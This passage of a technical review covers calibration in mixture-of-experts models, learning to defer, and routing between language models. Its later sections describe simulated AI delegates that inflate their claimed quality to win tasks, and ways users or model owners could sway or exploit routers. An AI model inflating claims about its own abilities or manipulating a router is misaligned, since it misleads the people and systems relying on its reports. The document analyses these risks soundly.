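The theorem that pooling calibrated forecasts loses calibration doesn't directly apply to current mixture-of-experts language models. The 1991 network blended its experts' probabilities, but an expert in a current model outputs a list of numbers that later layers process. The expert's gate weight isn't the probability that the expert is right either, so only the whole model's final probabilities can be calibrated.

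Li and Wicker measured the calibration of three mixtures after fine-tuning them on multiple-choice science questions. They grouped answers by the model's confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error with their router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 74.6% | 0.252 | 0.015 |
| Qwen | 80.4% | 0.127 | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek | 80.2% | 0.168 | 0.054 |

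All three were overconfident. Granite's average confidence was 99.8%, although it got a quarter of the questions wrong.

Li and Wicker's router learns a normal distribution for the scores instead of single values. It draws many sets of scores, averages the resulting weights and then selects the top experts. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each model. Choosing experts at random according to the original weights, with a fixed amount of randomness, was less reliable. It reduced Granite's calibration error to 0.107 but lowered its accuracy to 71.6%.

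These results don't show that sparse routing causes overconfidence, because every model in the comparison was a mixture. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a mixture, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with Qwen3-32B, a dense model of similar total size and training. When confidence was judged from the wording of the answers, the mixture was better calibrated, and its confidence better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. But this is one pair of models and one way of measuring confidence, and the paper calls for more comparisons.

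*Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) tested a fine-tuned Qwen mixture on sets of questions from outside its training distribution. A Bayesian correction that needs no extra parameters had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared, for example 3.0% on one set and 7.2% on another. Calibration on unfamiliar questions can therefore be improved, but it still varies with the type of question.

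### Routing uncertainty as a warning sign

A model's answer might be less reliable when the router spreads its weight evenly across experts. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) proposes using the entropy of the gate weights, which measures this spread, to estimate uncertainty in models that label the parts of an image.

Li and Wicker tested whether a router's uncertainty signals distinguish unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. They measured the probability that a random unfamiliar question looks more uncertain than a random familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ordinary gate entropy averaged 0.65 on Granite, and the spread of the scores in their new router averaged 0.75. The spread did much better than entropy on the distant subjects of medicine and law, and somewhat better on a set of hard science questions closer to the training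 set (0.71 against 0.63). On easy science questions, it reached 0.61, no better than entropy.

Router entropy is only indirect evidence about errors, since a model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly and a familiar one wrongly. High entropy may also mean that several experts would do equally well. A router can also give most of its weight to the wrong expert, so low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

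*Entropy-Aware Domain-Routed Mixture-of-Experts Speech-LLM Framework* (2026) describes a system that transcribes children's and adults' speech with one expert per domain and a shared expert trained on all the domains. The shared expert's weight in the output is the entropy of the router's probabilities over the domains, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With three domains, the shared expert gets 63% of the weight when the router is split evenly between two of them. It gets only 10% when the router puts 98% on one domain and 1% on each of the others, even if the favoured domain is wrong.

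### Routers and specialist algorithms compared

| | Specialist algorithms such as SBayes | Top-*k* router |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when an expert is awake? | The expert, or whoever designed its waking rule | The router |
| Can an expert decline? | Yes | No |
| What happens to the others? | Sleepers keep their weight | Unchosen experts get no training from that token |
| Is there a regret guarantee? | Yes, on each specialist's awake rounds | No |

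Even under "expert choice", the router calculates the scores, so the experts don't control the routing. The closest a chosen expert can get to abstaining is to output zeros, but it still takes up one of the *k* places and keeps its gate weight. SBayes would instead divide a sleeper's influence among the experts that are awake.

A sleeping expert loses nothing by missing a round, but an unchosen expert falls behind as the others improve. The network never computes the unchosen expert's output, so training can't show whether that expert would have done better. This resembles bandit feedback, but the usual correction, dividing by the probability of selection, is impossible under deterministic top-*k* selection because an unchosen expert's probability was zero. Shazeer and colleagues added noise to the scores, which gives such experts an occasional chance of selection, but they did this to balance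 the load rather than to correct the estimates.

The regret theorems for SBayes rely on a particular rule for updating weights after every outcome, so they don't apply to routers, which aren't trained with that rule. Developers also usually fix a router's parameters before people use the model. If an expert then keeps failing on a new kind of text, SBayes would shift weight to any awake expert that did better, while the fixed router would keep choosing the failing one.

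## Experiments and simulations on routing between separate models

A router can also choose between whole models, each with its own developer and price. Unlike the experts inside a single network, these models exist before the router does, and their owners may gain from being picked.

### Trading quality against cost

Before any model answers, the router estimates how likely each one is to answer the query well and weighs that against its price. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) analyses this choice with hypothetical prices. A typical query costs 1.5 cents on the most expensive model and 0.06 cents on the cheapest.

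Suppose a good answer is worth 10 cents. On an easy query, the cheap model succeeds with probability 0.90 and the expensive one with probability 0.95. The improvement is worth half a cent but costs 1.44 cents, so the router picks the cheap model. On a hard query, where the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.90, the improvement is worth 3 cents, so the router picks the expensive one.

If a fraction φ of queries goes to the expensive model, which costs ρ times as much as the cheap one, the total cost falls by a factor of

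$$\frac{\rho}{\varphi\rho+(1-\varphi)}.$$

With a price ratio of 25 and 5% of queries going to the expensive model, this factor is 11.4. With 2% it is 16.9, but only if all queries are about the same length. If each query in that 2% uses 100 times as many tokens as each of the others, the factor drops to about 1.5.

A calibrated router may save almost nothing. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time and the expensive one 99%, but nothing about a query indicates whether the cheap model will get it wrong. A router that predicts 0.90 for the cheap model every time is perfectly calibrated, but like a forecaster who announces the long-run average every day, it doesn't distinguish one case from another. To reach 98% accuracy, it must still send 89% of queries to the expensive model, which cuts the cost by a factor of only 1.12.

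A system can meet an overall quality target and still fail on one kind of case, as with the rare lung cancer mentioned earlier. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a hypothetical cheap model that is right on 99% of queries but wrong on every question about a particular kind of medication interaction. They suggest setting a minimum quality for each segment of the traffic.

### Learning to defer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, studied a classifier that learns to label inputs while also learning when to defer to an expert, such as a radiologist. Each training example contains an input, the correct label and the expert's answer. The loss is 1 whenever the final answer is wrong, whether it came from the classifier or the expert, so the best rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's most probable label.

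Training a network directly on this count of errors is hard because the count changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute that treats deferral as one more label. The network scores every label and the option to defer, and a softmax turns the scores into shares *s*. If the correct label is *y* and the expert's answer is *m*, the loss is

$$L=-\ln s_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\ln s_{\text{defer}}.$$

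The first term raises the share of the correct label, and the second raises the share for deferring, but only on examples the expert got right.

They proved that this loss is *consistent*, meaning that a network flexible enough to minimise it completely will make the same decisions as the best rule. If the expert is right with probability *p* and label *k* has probability η<sub>k</sub>, the loss is minimised when the label's share is η<sub>k</sub>/(1 + *p*) and deferral's share is *p*/(1 + *p*). Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert is right with probability 0.8. The labels then get shares of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06, and deferral gets 0.44. Deferral correctly has the largest share, because the expert's probability of being right (0.8) is higher than that of the most likely label (0.6).

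Training the classifier and the deferral rule together helps most when the classifier is too simple to learn the whole task. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the data contain two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. A simple classifier trained alone compromises between the groups and fits neither. Trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

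### Probabilities above 1

Users of such a system may want to know how likely the expert is to be right, as well as whether the system defers. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, showed that Mozannar and Sontag's method estimates this probability poorly. The method calculates the probability *p* from the deferral share *s* as *p* = *s*/(1 − *s*), so a share of 0.44 correctly gives about 0.8. But the share can exceed one half if the network hasn't fully minimised the loss, and a share of 0.6 gives an impossible probability of 1.5.

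Verma and Nalisnick tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the rest. The estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped those estimates at 1, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 7.58 percentage points.

Their repair trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and another for "the expert is right". Each outputs its own probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities need not sum to 1. The calibration error fell to 3.01 points, and accuracy improved slightly. On images of skin lesions, a measure of the distance between the expert's predicted and actual errors fell from 26.7 to 8.0. The expert in that test was another neural network, which received patient details that the classifier lacked.

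An impossible probability doesn't necessarily cause a wrong deferral, because the decision depends only on which share is largest. It becomes a problem when someone reads the number as a level of risk or compares it with the expert's fee.

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) later showed that the invalid probabilities came from a loss that treats labels and deferral symmetrically, not from the softmax itself. The paper proposed an asymmetric softmax loss that gives valid probabilities.

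*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) describes a further problem with the original approach when there are several experts. The estimate for each expert is its share divided by one minus the sum of all the experts' shares. If two experts are each right 80% of the time, both should have a share of 0.31. If the network gives the first expert 0.40 by mistake, the estimates become 1.37 for the first and 1.05 for the second, although the second expert's own share is correct. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) adds that minimising these early losses may not find a network that makes no errors, even if the networks under consideration include one.

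### Why early mistakes can last

The training data for these methods include the expert's answer to every example, but a router in use usually gets feedback only on the model it picked, as in the bandit setting described earlier.

Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 80%. A greedy router tries each once, then always picks the one with the better average so far. With probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, A gets its first query right and B gets its first one wrong. B's average is then 0 and A's will always be above 0, so the router never picks B again. It loses ten percentage points of accuracy indefinitely, and its records contain no sign of the loss.

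The opposite error, overrating a model, corrects itself because the router keeps picking that model and soon observes its failures. Errors last when they stop the router from collecting the evidence against them. Here B is as good as ever and only the router's estimate of it is wrong, whereas a neglected expert in a mixture-of-experts network falls behind because it gets too little training.

Even a good router produces misleading accuracy records. Suppose a strong model gets 99% of easy queries and 80% of hard ones right, while a weak model gets 95% and 40%. A router that sends easy queries to the weak model and hard ones to the strong model will record 95% accuracy for the weak model and 80% for the strong one. Anyone who used these averages to decide which model to keep would drop the stronger one.

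### Deferring to a busy expert

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either accepts a language model's answer or sends the query to a queue for review by a human expert. The system gets feedback on whether the model was right only if it defers, and only once the expert has reviewed the query.

The main experiments assign a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a review, and 0.03 per round to each query waiting in the queue. If the expert could reply at once, the system should defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 75%. Suppose the accuracy at some level of confidence is 60%. If the first review finds the answer correct, a greedy system estimates the accuracy at 100%, stops deferring at that level and never receives another label. This happens with probability 0.6 and adds 0.15 to the average loss on every later query at that level.

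Their algorithm, KL-PBD, instead uses a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate, so the system keeps deferring until it has good evidence that the model is reliable. It also defers less as the queue grows, because another review would delay the ones already waiting. With *K* confidence levels and *T* queries, KL-PBD's regret against the best policy grows only with ln *T* if every level's accuracy is clearly above or below the relevant thresholds. In the worst case, regret grows as √(*KT*), up to logarithmic factors, and Saketos and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better.

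They tested it with small Qwen language models. A model answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. The table gives the average regret of the four-billion-parameter model over 100,000 queries, on two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical questions:

| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
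| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Greedy version | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Treating agreement as the probability of being right | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |

Agreement was a poor guide to correctness on the medical questions, where even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time. On NuminaMath, agreement was informative enough that using it without adjustment beat KL-PBD, but not KL-PBD+.

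The greedy version was also erratic. In 100 runs with another small model on NuminaMath, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, and it tended to be highest in the runs where the router deferred least. Early luck skewed the router's choices in some runs but not others.

Accounting for the expert's queue mattered as much as learning. Methods that ignored the queue had more than 200 times the regret of KL-PBD+ when the expert could finish a review in only a fifth of the rounds, but ignoring it made almost no difference when reviews were immediate. All these results come from replaying stored questions with an expert who is always right.

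### Choosing which answers to judge

Few services can afford to judge every answer. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a router that receives scores for only *m* of *T* prompts. The router can select the current prompt or an earlier one for judging, and it picks the one that would provide the most information about kinds of query that have seldom been judged.

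The experiments used 60,000 rounds, six language models and scores that GPT-4 had already given to the models' answers. In one version, judging a prompt reveals the scores of all six models. In the other, it reveals only the score of the model that answered:

| Prompts judged | Regret, all six scores | Regret, one score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 3,583 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 2,296 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 1,568 |

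Judging all six answers to 1,000 prompts takes 6,000 scores, but led to less than half the regret of 20,000 scores collected one per prompt. Part of the difference arises because a router that receives only one score per prompt must also use some prompts to try out models. Still, running every model on a small sample of prompts seems worthwhile where the extra computation is feasible.

Going back to earlier prompts helped when the router saw one score at a time. With 20,000 judgments, it gave a regret of 1,568, compared with 2,091 for always judging the current prompt. When the router saw all six scores, it made little difference, and with 1,000 judgments it was slightly worse.

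Wei and colleagues also prove a regret bound for the one-score version, of order *dT*√(*K*/*m*) for *K* models and prompts described by *d* numbers. With the 40 numbers per prompt and 20,000 judgments they used, the bound is about 42,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, far above the regret of 1,568 they observed. The bound describes how regret falls with more feedback much better than it predicts the size of the regret.

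### Correcting an answer after buying it

Standard deferral uses the expert's answer unchanged, so an expert with a steady bias looks useless. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) lets the system correct the answer first. Before buying an answer, the system chooses an expert and a correction formula, which it then applies to the expert's answer. It sees the true outcome every round but only the answers it buys. Calibeating uses a similar idea, but its aggregator sees every forecast for free.

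Learning a correction makes the feedback problem harder. Suppose the system's own temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 4. An expert charges a fee of 0.5 per answer, and its forecasts are 3 degrees too warm on average, with random errors that add 1 to its average squared error. Uncorrected, its average squared error plus fee is 9 + 1 + 0.5 = 10.5. Subtracting the full 3 degrees reduces this total to 1.5, well below 4. But if the system has so far learned to subtract only one degree, the total is 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5. A router that judged the expert by this total would stop buying its answers and never learn the rest of the correction.

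Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm allows for this by limiting how much losses from unfinished corrections can influence its estimates, and by giving a bonus to experts whose corrected answers might still have low losses. If linear models describe both the best corrections and the resulting errors, its regret is of order √*T* ln *T* with high probability.

On four test streams, one synthetic and three based on weather data, the algorithm had a lower total cost than seven methods that used answers without correcting them. Compared with the best of the seven on each stream, its cost was 7.3% lower on the Jena data and 1.7% to 2.7% lower on the other three. Most of the gain seems to come from correcting the answers rather than from choosing which ones to buy. When Montreuil and colleagues gave other routers the same correction method, the best of them matched the algorithm on three of the four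 streams.

The gain also depends on the fee. On the Jena data, raising the fee fifty-fold cut the share of rounds with a purchase from 96% to 0.1%, and the advantage over the best rival shrank to 0.2%. None of the experts in these tests was a language model or gave deliberately misleading predictions.

### Routing by inflated claims

Some proposed systems let AI agents advertise their own quality when they compete for tasks. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated a router that believes these claims. There were ten agents, called delegates, with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven made nearly accurate claims, and three inflated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45. Prakash ran 100 tasks under each of three rules:

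| Routing rule | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Highest claimed quality | 0.55 |
| Random choice | 0.68 |
| Highest verified quality | 0.95 |

This result follows largely from the set-up. Low-quality delegates made inflated claims that were the highest in the pool, so a router that always picks the highest claim was bound to choose badly. "Verified quality" was the true quality built into the simulation, so a router given this value would necessarily find the best delegate.

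Prakash then varied the share of dishonest delegates, the size of the inflation and the number of delegates. Believing the claims was worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 configurations, mostly those with many dishonest delegates and large inflation. With less inflation, the claims still carried some information, so believing them could be better than choosing at random.

A small test with real models gives little further support. Prakash used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku told to answer in one or two sentences, whose claimed quality was the highest. Over ten tasks judged by Sonnet, routing by claimed quality scored 8.90 out of 10, while routing by verified quality and random choice both scored 9.30. Routing by verified quality always picked Sonnet, so Sonnet was judging its own answers.

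The simulated router also never learns from results. The gap between what an inflating delegate claimed and what it delivered was about 0.4, while the random variation in quality was only 0.05, so a router that checked a single result would have detected the inflation. Inflated claims are more dangerous when results are hard to judge, or when new delegates can keep arriving without a track record.

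### An auction for each query

A router could instead make providers pay for overstating their quality. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, propose a *reverse auction*, in which sellers compete to serve one buyer. For each query:

1. Each provider reports a probability that the buyer will accept its model's answer, and the cost of producing it.
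2. The buyer computes a score for each provider, which is the value of an acceptable answer times the reported probability, minus the reported cost.
3. The provider with the highest score answers, if that score is positive.
4. An automatic evaluator accepts or rejects the answer.
5. The buyer pays the winner the full value if the evaluator accepts the answer and nothing if it doesn't, minus the runner-up's score (or zero if that is negative) in either case.

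Suppose an acceptable answer is worth 20 cents. Answering costs provider A 12 cents, and A estimates that its answer will pass with probability 0.9, so its score if it reports honestly is 0.9 × 20 − 12 = 6. The runner-up, B, scores 4. A receives 16 cents if its answer passes and pays 4 cents if it fails. Its expected payment is therefore 14 cents, and its expected profit is 2 cents.

A's report affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. If A understated its score and lost, it would give up the 2 cents. If its honest score were only 3 and it exaggerated to beat B, it would expect to lose 1 cent. Reporting its honest score is therefore at least as good for A as reporting any other, whatever its rivals bid.

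The theorem covers honesty only about the overall score, not about the two numbers behind it, so A could equally report a probability of 0.8 and a cost of 10 cents. More importantly, the probability is A's belief about whether the evaluator will accept the answer, not whether the answer is good. If the evaluator tends to accept fluent but wrong answers, a provider whose model writes them should bid high, and the auction will send it more queries.

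An honest bidder can still be wrong about its own success rate. If A's answers actually pass only 70% of the time, its true score is 2, but it bids 6 and wins. A then loses 2 cents a query on average, and the buyer misses B's better offer. Chen and colleagues bound the total value lost through such errors by both sides, but the bound can be loose. If the probability of success follows a logistic curve and each side's typical error is 0.5 in log odds, the bound is 10 cents, half the value of the answer.

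The theorem also assumes that a provider would learn nothing new about its own chances from rivals' bids. In practice, low bids from everyone else may be a sign that the query is hard. If knowing the best rival score would change a provider's probability by at most δ, the provider can gain at most δ times the value of the answer by misreporting. With δ = 0.05, the maximum gain is 1 cent.

Chen and colleagues tested the auction on stored answers from 11 language models to six sets of questions. Averaged over a range of spending levels, it achieved higher quality than five other routers on all six sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, it led the best rival by 0.03 on one set of programming problems, 0.017 on mathematics and at most 0.005 on the other four. The bids came from small neural networks that the researchers had trained to predict correctness, so the experiment shows that such bids can be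 accurate enough to route well, but it doesn't show that real companies would bid honestly.

### Have model owners gamed real routers?

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) and *RerouteGuard* (2026) both found that users' inputs can sway a router's choice of model. None of these studies reports a model's owner manipulating a deployed router, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because none of them looked for it. Prakash's simulation makes its delegates inflate their claims, and Chen and colleagues never tested their auction with real sellers.

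An owner could also exploit a router's trust without making false claims, by earning a good record with an expensive model and then quietly substituting a cheaper one under the same name. A router that judges few answers would be slow to detect the substitution. With a budget of 1,000 judgments for 60,000 prompts, Wei and colleagues' one-score algorithm judges one of every 60 answers a model gives. Because it may pick an older answer to judge, its first few judgments after the substitution could all be of answers from the replaced model.
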